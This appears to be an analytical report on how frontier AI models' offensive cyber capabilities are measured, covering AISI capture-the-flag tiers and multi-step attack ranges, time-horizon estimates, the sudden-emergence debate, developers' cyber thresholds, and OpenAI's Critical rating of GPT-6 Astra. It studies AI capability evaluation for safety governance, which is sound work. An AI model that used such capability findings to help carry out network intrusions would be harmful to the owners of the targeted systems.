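Readers need the average success rate and the number of attempts, as well as the count of tasks solved at least once. In AISI's tests on expert-level tasks, as reported by OpenAI, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 52.4% of single attempts and solved 71.4% of tasks within five attempts. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 66.7% and 90.5%. Comparing GPT-5.4's five-attempt figure with GPT-5.5's single-attempt figure would make the older model look more capable.

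### AISI's four difficulty tiers

AISI avoids part of the weighting problem by reporting its CTF results separately for four difficulty tiers, so readers can see where progress is happening. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023. By late 2025 they averaged 50%, and AISI had tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task. Since then, the lower tiers have become much less useful for distinguishing leading models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that every current frontier model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, and that GPT-5.5 scored 99% at practitioner level and 71.4% at expert level.

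A pooled score would hide most of this. Only eight of the 70 tasks in the subset AISI uses for historical comparisons are expert-level, so that tier has a weight of 11%.

| Difficulty tier | Tasks | Weight in a pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | 26% |
| Apprentice | 25 | 36% |
| Practitioner | 19 | 27% |
| Expert | 8 | 11% |

A model that solved every task below expert level but no expert-level tasks would score 89%. Solving all the expert-level tasks as well would raise its score by only 11 points, to 100%.

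Reporting by tier makes each result somewhat less precise, because it comes from fewer tasks. GPT-5.5's score of 66.7% at expert level has a published margin of error of ±15.9 points. A pooled score would have a narrower margin, but mainly because it would include many tasks that every leading model already solves.

### Two figures for the same model

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. The Decoder's later article on GPT-5.5 gave an AISI figure of 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also has two figures.

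| Model | Earlier account | The Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 73% (AISI) | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% (OpenAI's system card) | 71.4% |

In the earlier accounts Mythos Preview leads by about six points, and in The Decoder's GPT-5.5 leads by about three.

The percentages suggest a set of 21 tasks with five attempts at each, or 105 attempts in total, which fits all the expert-level figures given to one decimal place, including the five-attempt results. On that assumption, 68.6% is 72 successes and 73% is 77. One task that changed from always solved to never solved would account for the difference of five successes.

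The Decoder doesn't explain the change. AISI may have repeated the runs and got a slightly different result by chance. It may also have added, removed or corrected tasks, since The Decoder counts 95 tasks in the suite and a later AISI post counts 96. A different model version is a less likely cause, because the newer Mythos Preview that AISI tested performed better and should have raised the score.

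Whatever the cause, the difference is much smaller than the margin of error on such results, so it isn't evidence that Mythos Preview got worse. The figures also don't establish which of the two models is better, because GPT-5.5's lead is within the margin of error, according to The Decoder.

Changing the task list could move a pooled score even more easily. Suppose a model solves every task below expert level and half the expert tasks. It would score 94% on the 70-task subset and 89% on a 95-task suite with 21 expert tasks. The score would drop only because expert tasks make up a larger share of the 95-task suite.

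Results for the same model name also differ on the cyber range "The Last Ones". GPT-5.5 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts according to OpenAI's system card, 2 of 10 according to The Decoder and 3 of 10 according to AISI's later post on time horizons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch. A result should therefore be reported with the model version, test date and task suite version.

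### Why difficulty tiers do not reveal autonomy

A table that splits results into four difficulty tiers does not show how they change with human help, because difficulty is independent of autonomy. CyScenarioBench distinguishes single tasks, sequences of steps and whole campaigns, which differ in length and complexity, but a tester could run any of them with or without a person helping.

A breakdown by skill has the same limitation. Irregular's skill taxonomy leaves out planning and orchestration because they are not unique to security, although the company monitors them in its tests. These are the abilities a model most needs when nobody is directing it, so a model could score well on each skill in the taxonomy and still depend on a person to decide what to do next.

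With four difficulty tiers and three autonomy levels, a complete table would have 12 cells. Unassisted runs on AISI's CTF suite fill four of them. Two models could each solve 39% of a set of hard tasks alone, but with hints from a person, one might solve 45% and the other 90%. The unassisted results would not show how much more the second model could help an attacker.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* judges that the model's improvement matters most to novices and moderately skilled operators. This judgement concerns assisted use, which the success rates on Irregular's challenges do not measure.

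OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card includes VulnLMP, an open-ended search for flaws in widely used software. GPT-5.5 worked for days within campaigns that were "supervised and redirected over time". It found credible leads but did not independently produce a working attack from start to finish. The description leaves open whether people or software did the redirecting, so readers can't tell whether these runs were assisted. If people did, averaging VulnLMP with the range results would mix autonomy levels as well as types of task.

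A table that split only the unassisted runs of Models A and B into difficulty tiers would have the same gap. It would show B ahead overall, 35% to 10%, but not that A reaches 80% when a person helps.

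## Why steady improvement can look like a sudden capability

A model can improve for months and still score zero on a test that counts only complete attacks. A multi-step attack fails if any step fails, so improvements at each step barely raise the completion rate until almost every step is reliable. After that, a small further improvement can raise the rate sharply.

### The chain calculation

Suppose an attack has *n* steps that a model must complete in order. It succeeds at each step with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a failed step ends the run. The chance of completing the first two steps is p × p, and the chance of completing them all is

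P(completion) = pⁿ.

The model completes at least *k* steps with probability pᵏ, so the average number of steps it completes is

p + p² + … + pⁿ = p(1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p).

The table applies both formulas to an attack of 32 steps, the length of AISI's range "The Last Ones".

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Completion rate | Chance of at least one completion in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
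| 80% | 4 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% | Over 99% |

The failure rate per step falls by half or slightly more from each row to the next. The average number of steps completed rises fairly evenly, but the completion rate stays near zero for two rows and then climbs to 19%, 52% and 72%. A tester who does ten runs and reports only whether any succeeded will probably report failure when the success rate per step is 90% and success when it is 95%.

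The completion rate rises sharply when the failure rate per step falls to about 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of steps. For a 32-step attack, that is a failure rate of about 3%, which gives a completion rate of 36%. A 100-step attack reaches about the same completion rate only when the failure rate falls to 1%. Two testers using cyber ranges of different lengths could therefore conclude that the same ability first appeared in different models.

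A 3% completion rate is also more dangerous than it looks in a small test. At a 90% success rate per step, ten runs would all fail 71% of the time, but an attacker who could try 100 similar networks would expect about three successes.

### Retries, other routes and unequal steps

None of the formula's assumptions hold in real attacks. Retries probably matter most. If a model detects that a step has failed and can try again, its chance of completing that step within *r* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^r. A model with an 80% chance per attempt completes all 32 steps 0.08% of the time with one attempt per step, 27% with two and 77% with three. A new model that is better at detecting its own mistakes can therefore have a much higher completion rate without any gain in security skill.

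A larger token budget raises completion rates partly because it allows more retries. Retries don't help a model that lacks the skill for a step, and on a defended network a failed attempt may end the attack.

Alternative routes also raise the completion rate. Suppose a ten-step stretch of the attack has a second, independent route of the same length. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, one route works 60% of the time and at least one works 84% of the time. This raises the completion rate for the whole attack from 19% to 27%. AISI builds its ranges as sequential chains, so alternative routes matter less there than on a real network. Irregular allows for branching in CyScenarioBench by describing each scenario as an attack tree, which records what every step depends on.

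For a given average success rate per step, the completion rate is highest when all the steps are equally hard. If a task has 31 steps with a 99% success rate and one with a 5% success rate, the average is 96%. With 32 equal steps at that average, the completion rate would be 28%. The actual rate is 0.99³¹ × 0.05, or 4%, because the one hard step blocks nearly every run.

The number of steps is also partly the designer's choice. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" as grouped into nine milestones and scores progress by milestone. If the milestones were equally long, a 95% success rate per step would correspond to 83% per milestone. A per-step success rate therefore means little unless the report defines a step, and partial credit counted in steps can't be compared with partial credit counted in milestones.

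### Help at the step that blocks the rest

Human help can make up for a single weak step. In the example with one step at 5%, suppose successive models improve only at that step, to 20%, 50% and then 90%. The four models' unassisted completion rates would be 4%, 15%, 37% and 66%. If a person always got the model past the blocking step, all four would complete 73% of runs. A tester who ran the first model with this help would see an ability that would not be obvious in unassisted runs until the third or fourth model.

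This works only when failures are concentrated in one place. If each of the 32 steps succeeds 95% of the time, perfect help with one of them raises the completion rate from 19% to only 20%. A large gain from a single hint therefore suggests a bottleneck that the next model may remove, while a small gain suggests that failures are spread across the attack and reliability has to improve throughout.

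One AISI result looks like a bottleneck. On "The Last Ones", the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. To find out whether it lacked a skill or the ability to keep a long plan going, a tester could start fresh runs where it stalled, supplying everything the earlier steps would have produced. If the model then got past the step, the run's length was probably the problem. If it still failed, a person could complete that step and hand back control to see how much of the remaining attack the model could do.

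### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

AISI has published results for two ranges, each with a planned sequence of steps. "The Last Ones" runs from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of a corporate network. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system and, according to The Decoder, has seven steps. AISI tested two checkpoints (versions saved at different points in development) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

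| Model | Average steps on "The Last Ones" | Completions of "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first account | About 22 | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, later account | No figure stated | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | At least 19 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

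The "at least 19" is calculated from the six complete runs, which total 192 steps at 32 steps each. That averages 19.2 steps across all ten runs, even if the other four completed no steps. If those four got as far as the first checkpoint's failed runs did, the average would be about 26.

If we count only completions, the first Mythos checkpoint did something that Opus 4.6 could not do at all. But the average number of steps completed rose from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for the checkpoint, or from halfway to about two-thirds of the way. Both results are less surprising under the simple chain model, where these averages correspond to success rates of about 95.3% and 97.6% per step, so the failure rate per step roughly halved. The same model predicts that completion rates would rise from 22% to 46%.

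The actual completion rates were lower, at 0% and 30%. Chance could explain the difference, since a model with a 22% completion rate would fail ten times in a row 9% of the time. But later steps may also be harder than earlier ones. The first checkpoint's ten runs totalled about 220 steps, and its three complete runs account for 96 of them, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps. That is barely further than Opus 4.6 got on average, so most of the rise in the average came from the three complete runs.

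"Cooling Tower" shows why the number of steps shouldn't be treated as a measure of difficulty. A model with a 97.6% chance of success at each step would complete a seven-step attack 84% of the time, yet the first Mythos checkpoint never completed this one. AISI reported that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, and The Decoder reported the same of GPT-5.5. Neither result is therefore strong evidence about how well the models can attack industrial equipment, which is the skill the range was meant to add.

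### Two counts for GPT-5.5

AISI reported two counts for GPT-5.5 in separate publications. The 2 of 10 comes from AISI's first evaluation of the model at the end of April, and also appears in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI reported 3 of 10 without explaining the change.

AISI may have done ten new runs. If GPT-5.5's true completion rate were 25%, two separate batches of ten would give different counts 79% of the time. The model version may also have changed. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* labels the curve on AISI's May chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", the name of a separate version of the model, but AISI writes only "GPT-5.5" in its text. The May count is the better figure for comparing GPT-5.5 with the newer Mythos checkpoint, and the April count is better for comparing it with the first. Adding the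 counts to get 5 of 20 would be justified only if the runs were separate and the model was the same.

### Does 6 of 10 beat 3 of 10?

The first Mythos checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one did so twice as often, but this is weak evidence that the newer one is better. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The figure is 21% for the gap between the first checkpoint and Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 0 of 10 attempts. It is 1% for the gap between Opus 4.6 and the newer checkpoint, so only that gap is hard to attribute to chance.

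"Cooling Tower" adds some support, since the newer checkpoint completed it and the first did not. If the first checkpoint's result was also 0 of 10, that gap alone would occur by chance 21% of the time. Two results in the same direction make a real improvement more likely, and newer versions of a model are often better. But these results don't justify quoting the doubling as a measured effect.

AISI would need 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. It estimates that a full run of 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much. Even at that price, 90 runs would cost less than $40,000.

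### How a time horizon is measured

The completion rate on one fixed attack is a poor measure of steady progress because it stays near zero and then jumps to near 100%. A time horizon avoids this by measuring the task length at which the model's success rate drops to a chosen level. In the 32-step example, models with per-step success rates of 80%, 90%, 95%, 98% and 99% would complete attacks of about 3, 7, 14, 34 and 69 steps half the time. Each length is two to two and a half times the previous one, with no sudden jump.

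Evaluators measure a task's length by the time a skilled human needs to complete it, instead of by the number of steps. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in its suite of short, self-contained challenges. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. It then runs each model on all the tasks and fits a curve of success against task length.

A common choice of curve is

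P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time at 30-minute tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With a steeper curve, where *b* is 2, the 80% horizon would be one hour. So a report has to state the success rate along with the horizon.

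The choice of tasks matters just as much. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) describes a June 2025 study that measured difficulty by human task time across five public benchmarks and put the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes. On its own suite, AISI put the horizon at over an hour by mid-2025. Peters lists single-shot testing among the study's limitations, which may explain part of this tenfold gap. The growth estimates are much closer, with the horizon doubling roughly every five months for Peters and every eight for AISI.

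### From eight months to 4.7

AISI made its eight-month estimate in November 2025, based on experts' estimates of task length. It called the figure an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

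The two estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The earlier one included models from 2023, while the later one started when progress had already sped up. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the same pattern in results from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested tasks with ten security professionals. The firm estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months for the period since 2019, but 5.7 months since 2024.

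The 4.7-month doubling time doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also used results from METR, a research non-profit, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, although the two organisations tested slightly different sets of models.

Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored well above both trends, and the measure stopped working. The longest task in AISI's suite takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, and for the sixth once AISI lifted the limit of 2.5 million tokens.

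Locating the point on the curve where success falls to 80% requires tasks that the model sometimes fails. If the model fails none of the long tasks, horizons of 15 hours and 150 hours fit the data about equally well. AISI could calculate a horizon only because the token limit caused some failures, and it says that horizons become impossible to calculate without the limit. For the newest models, the horizon therefore partly measures how much work fits into 2.5 million tokens.

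Six tasks are also a small sample. By the exact binomial method, a model that reliably solves all six might reliably solve as few as 54% of similar tasks. AISI has only a few human timings for these six, which adds to the uncertainty. It declined to say whether the two models marked a new, faster trend or a one-off break. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI kept raising its forecasts throughout 2026 and progress still exceeded them.

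### What one horizon leaves out

A single horizon combines different skills. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is four hours for reverse engineering and 15 minutes for attacks on websites. A suite with equal numbers of both tasks would give a horizon between the two that describes neither skill, and adding more reverse-engineering tasks would lengthen it even if the model didn't change. AISI notes that its suite covers only some of the abilities an attack needs. A skill that the suite doesn't test, such as avoiding detection, could fail to improve while the horizon doubled.

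How long a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. AISI points out that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. Two models with the same time horizon can therefore fail on different tasks.

The horizon also describes only unassisted runs, so it doesn't show how much a hint would help. A tester could fit one curve to the unassisted runs and another to runs with a fixed amount of help, and publish both horizons.

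### The dispute over sudden emergence

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many abilities seemed to appear suddenly in larger models because of how researchers had scored them. For example, if an arithmetic test gives credit only when every digit of an answer is right, the score behaves like pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting each digit right and n is the number of digits. When they scored the same answers by their distance from the correct answer, improvement looked gradual. The models they tested are now obsolete, but the same mathematics applies to attacks, with steps in place of digits.

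Some apparent jumps in cyber results shrink in this way. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, but other models scored between these two results. The Decoder reports 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. The tasks are also scored all-or-nothing, so models may have been getting closer to the flag for some time before any of them scored.

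The reply is that harm depends on completing the attack. An attacker who needs the data in a protected database gains little from a model that always stops one step short. AISI built its ranges because real attacks chain dozens of steps together, whereas even expert-level tasks test skills in isolation. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* gives a similar reason for scoring whole operations as well as single steps. On this view, a rise in the completion rate from 0% to 60% is a real change in what an attacker can do, even if the underlying skills improved smoothly.

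Both arguments hold. The choice of metric can explain why a jump surprised people, but it can't make the jump harmless. The completion rate deserves more weight when judging present danger, though it is an imperfect measure of harm because an intruder who stops at step 22 may already have stolen passwords. Average steps and the place where runs stall are more useful for anticipating the next model. For example, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with no completions, which was a sign that a complete attack might not be far off.

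All-or-nothing scoring also doesn't fully explain what happened in 2026. If it were the only cause of the jump, the jump should have disappeared on a smoother measure. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also broke away from the trend in time horizons, which are designed to be smooth. This is some evidence of a real acceleration, though it is weakened by how imprecise time horizons become at the top of AISI's suite. In December, The Straits Times quoted AISI as calling the rate of progress since April "striking" and seeing no evidence that it would slow down. That remark was based on a test called Zero Energy, which can't settle the dispute because it has no agreed steps for measuring partial progress.

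## Comparing developers that define their levels differently

A developer adds safeguards in response to a completion rate or a time horizon only if it concludes from the result that its model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its safety framework calls for more protection. Each developer writes its own thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum collected six members' thresholds as they stood in January 2026. The paraphrase below omits Microsoft's Low and Medium levels and Meta's threshold for large-scale fraud.

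| Developer and level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help in finding new, high-value flaws and automating attacks on them |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of zero-days |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
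| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automatically take over a company-sized network that follows best security practice, from start to finish |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Automatically find critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software and reliably exploit them before defenders can fix them |
| Microsoft, High | Give a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Give a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws, or enable a well-resourced expert to use novel strategies against hardened targets |
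| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems with no human intervention, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |

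The Forum's two shared ideas, help for non-experts and attacks without human involvement, both appear in the table. Help can be knowledge, instructions or troubleshooting that reduces the skill, time or resources an attack requires.

Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft define their thresholds by the help a person gets from the model, while Meta and OpenAI define theirs by what the model automates. Only Anthropic's wording covers both. The Forum also notes that the frameworks contain little about highly skilled attackers, who could do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception.

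### Changes since January 2026

Anthropic's row is out of date. It comes from version 2.2 of the company's policy, which was replaced with a complete rewrite 11 days after the Forum published its report, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyber. The change does not show that Anthropic has stopped managing cyber risk, because the company handles some legal requirements, such as those of California's SB 53, in separate documents.

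The rewrite also changed what Anthropic commits to at each threshold. The policy now lists the company's own plans alongside stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

OpenAI's wording, from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), was still in force in September 2026, when the company applied it to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had announced that August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework to reflect future models and the settings they work in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates to 2023.

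A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes cyber risk partly as lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, an idea missing from both of the company's thresholds in the table. A reader who saw only the thresholds might wrongly conclude that OpenAI ignores unskilled attackers.

The information in the other four developers' rows is from January 2026 and may be out of date. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July.

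### Breaking the thresholds into parts

Splitting the thresholds into six parts makes them easier to compare. Microsoft's Critical level and both of OpenAI's levels have alternative conditions, so each condition has its own row. "Unstated" means not stated in the wording the Forum collected, though a developer may define a term elsewhere in its framework.

| Condition | User's skill | Human involvement | Target defences | Zero-days | Stages covered | Scale of harm |
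|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderate | Person uses a model that automates exploitation | Unstated | Required | Finding and exploiting flaws | Unstated |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Unstated | Help or automation | Unstated | An example | Unstated | Destructive |
| Google DeepMind | Unstated | Person gets help | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Severe |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Unstated | Automated | Best practice | Unstated | Whole attack | Unstated |
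| Meta, Cyber 2 | Unstated | Automated | Best practice | Required | Finding and exploiting flaws | Unstated |
| Microsoft High | Low to medium | Person gets help | Unstated | An example | Creating and conducting attacks | Highly disruptive or destructive |
| Microsoft Critical, novice | Low | Person gets help | Unstated | Unstated | Finding and exploiting flaws | Unstated |
| Microsoft Critical, expert | Expert | Person gets help | Hardened | Unstated | Developing and executing strategies | Unstated |
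| OpenAI High, operations | Unstated | Automated | Reasonably hardened | Unstated | Whole attack | Unstated |
| OpenAI High, flaws | Unstated | Automated | Unstated | Unstated | Finding and exploiting flaws | Unstated |
| OpenAI Critical, zero-days | Unstated | None | Hardened | Required | Finding flaws and building exploits | Unstated |
| OpenAI Critical, attacks | Unstated | Goal only | Hardened | Unstated | Whole attack | Unstated |

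None of the 12 conditions includes all six parts. Nine omit the scale of harm, eight omit the user's skill, and six omit the target's defences. Only three require zero-days, although the Forum reports that nearly every company treats discovering them as a major marker.

Leaving out the user's skill hardly matters if the model does everything itself. But a condition that doesn't mention the target's defences would let a success against an old, unpatched machine count as much as one against a well-protected bank.

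Even the stated parts leave room for judgement. The Forum notes that there is no agreement on how much help counts as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", or on what "state of the art" security includes. Meta does give an example of a well-protected company network, one with full patching and multi-factor login. "Automated" is also ambiguous, because it may or may not cover a system that pauses for a person's approval before each break-in. Requiring that approval could lower a run by one or more levels on the academic scales of autonomy.

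Developers also use the word "critical" differently, so a headline that a model is "critical" means little without the developer's name. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the frameworks side by side. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and Amazon has Critical Capability Thresholds. At Microsoft, Critical is the highest of four levels. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. OpenAI reserves the term for a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and requires safeguards while such a model is in development. At OpenAI's High level, safeguards against misuse must be in place before deployment.

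### Why the thresholds do not form a ladder

One threshold is stricter than another if every model that meets it also meets the other, but not the reverse. Many pairs fail this test. OpenAI's High condition on whole operations is stricter on autonomy than Microsoft's Critical condition on experts, but looser on target defences. Two imaginary models show the effect:

| | OpenAI High, operations | Microsoft Critical, expert |
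|---|---|---|
| Model F attacks reasonably hardened networks alone but can't help an expert with stronger defences | Yes | No |
| Model G gets an expert past the hardest steps on a strongly defended network but stalls when alone | No | Yes |

Alternative conditions complicate the comparison further. Model F would probably reach Microsoft's Critical level anyway, because a low-skilled person could start it and let it find and exploit major flaws. So the same model could be High on OpenAI's scale, for automating whole operations, and Critical on Microsoft's.

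Whole thresholds can also be impossible to rank, because a model can meet either one without meeting the other. A model that takes over fully patched company networks using stolen passwords and configuration mistakes, with no novel methods, would meet Meta's Cyber 1 threshold but not OpenAI's Critical threshold. The reverse is true of a model that finds zero-days in many hardened products but fails to navigate a large network.

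With six parts to compare, it is unsurprising that few pairs of thresholds can be ordered by strictness. If either of two thresholds were equally likely to be the stricter one on each part, independently of the other parts, one would be stricter on all six only 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). Real thresholds have more in common than this calculation assumes, and a few pairs can be ordered. For example, a model that meets OpenAI's zero-day condition would almost certainly meet Amazon's threshold, because a moderately skilled person with access to the model could start it running.

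A model's uplift also depends on what it is compared with. Amazon counts only help beyond other publicly available research or tools, and Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Suppose moderately skilled people succeed at some task 10% of the time with public tools, and a new model raises this to 40%, an uplift of 30 percentage points. If an equally capable model comes out six months later, when the first is freely available, its uplift is zero. The second developer could truthfully report that its model crosses no threshold, even though the two models can do the same things.

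A fixed baseline avoids this, and some biological thresholds have one. OpenAI's, as quoted by METR, uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. None of the cyber thresholds the Forum collected includes a baseline year.

### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical cyber level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that level. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the level. The system card, which OpenAI published two days later, gives more detail on the evidence.

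| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | 100% | Counts the best of five attempts, and Astra may have seen the flaws in training |
| OpenAI's own version, 20 newer flaws | Much higher success than GPT-5.6 Sol, and two zero-days found along the way | Small set, one piece of software |
| Sandbox Bench, 22 challenges, nearly all using zero-days | 10 solved, compared with 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra had the source code |
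| A hardened browser, with experts supervising | Working attack after 29 hours on a weaker build, then 12 more hours for the official release | Number of attempts unpublished |
| A hardened operating system, with experts supervising | Full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours | Attacker needs access to the machine first |

The training concern is well founded. OpenAI reports that on one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that.

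The expert-led runs are the best evidence on autonomy. Despite the name, OpenAI restricted the experts to supervising safety and checking results. They could not offer ideas or knowledge, or influence the direction of the research. Astra got an initial prompt with the goal, the target's source code and builds, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies that work on parts of the task). This setup is a clear improvement on VulnLMP, a now-retired OpenAI test that left readers unsure whether people had redirected the model.

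It is safer to count the browser result as two unassisted runs, with a human decision between them, than as one run of 41 hours. Astra's first success was against a build that the experts later found to lack some of the product's protections. They then asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release. OpenAI reports no technical advice in that request, but the experts had noticed the problem and set the next task. The test doesn't show whether Astra would have noticed on its own that its attack would not work on the real product.

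OpenAI's summaries are also looser than its threshold. OpenAI uses the phrase "without human intervention" in the threshold but "without a person guiding each step" in its explanation. A system that needed guidance at every tenth step would fit the explanation but not the threshold. The expert-led runs appear to meet the stricter wording, apart from the decision between the two browser runs.

The requirements for "many" and "all severity levels" are harder to meet. OpenAI describes expert-led work on two targets, the browser and the operating system. Sandbox Bench adds ten successes, but these were against software like that in OpenAI's internal systems, and the company says it does not rely on that software as its main line of defence. OpenAI's accounts also have minor inconsistencies. In its September announcement, it said that Astra had combined several flaws in the operating system, but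 in the system card it says that one was enough.

This evidence mostly concerns the zero-day condition. The later Zero Energy result is more relevant to whole attacks on hardened targets, given only a goal, though the models started inside that network and its patches were out of date. OpenAI needed only one of the two conditions to be met, and its judgement on zero-days is reasonable, since a developer deciding on safeguards needs less certainty than a researcher estimating a success rate.

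### Does Irregular's result contradict OpenAI's?

Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI and found that it could consistently exploit serious flaws in real products, but saw no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets". This sounds different from OpenAI's own decision that Astra can break into many hardened systems. The system card includes both.

Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", but its case studies suggest what the term excludes. Astra found zero-days in the latest release of a widely used database and on an up-to-date phone, so current patches alone can't make a target fully hardened. Irregular's browser test had the content sandbox switched off, which is a clearer reason not to call that target fully hardened. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself.

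The testing conditions also differed. Irregular's environments had no public internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and dozens of subagents, so Irregular's lack of successes does not disprove OpenAI's.

The differences in wording and conditions probably each explain part of the disagreement. But Irregular's larger and more varied set of targets is better evidence of how widely Astra succeeds than two chosen examples, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. The two accounts can both be true if Astra can break some hardened products with a lot of computing power and time, but can't reliably break most of them.

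To check this, readers would need the number of attempts and a list of the protections enabled on each target. OpenAI is withholding product names and configurations because some flaws may still be unpatched. That is a good reason to delay, but OpenAI could publish the details once the flaws are patched.

### The same evidence against other thresholds

Applying the other developers' thresholds to the same model gives different results. These placements are inferences from the September evidence, not the developers' own judgements, and they assume access to Astra without its safeguards.

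| Threshold | Does Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Very likely | It found and exploited new flaws in important software from a short prompt |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Probably | It built chains of zero-days, though nobody tested a destructive attack |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | The threshold needs an estimate of added harm, which no test supplied |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Not shown | The expert-led tests attacked individual products, not a whole company network |
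| Meta, Cyber 2 | Probably | It exploited unknown flaws in popular software, but the published results don't establish reliability |
| Microsoft High | Probably | A person of medium skill could start the same runs, but no trial measured this |
| Microsoft Critical | Probably | Either condition could apply: a novice could start a run, and an expert could use the browser attack |
| OpenAI Critical | Yes, according to OpenAI | It found and exploited zero-days in hardened products without technical guidance |

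The answers for Amazon and Microsoft depend on the argument that a person who can start an agent and leave it alone should do at least as well as the agent. That is less certain for a novice here than on a simple puzzle, because someone had to assemble the source code, builds and research tools and run a large group of subagents.

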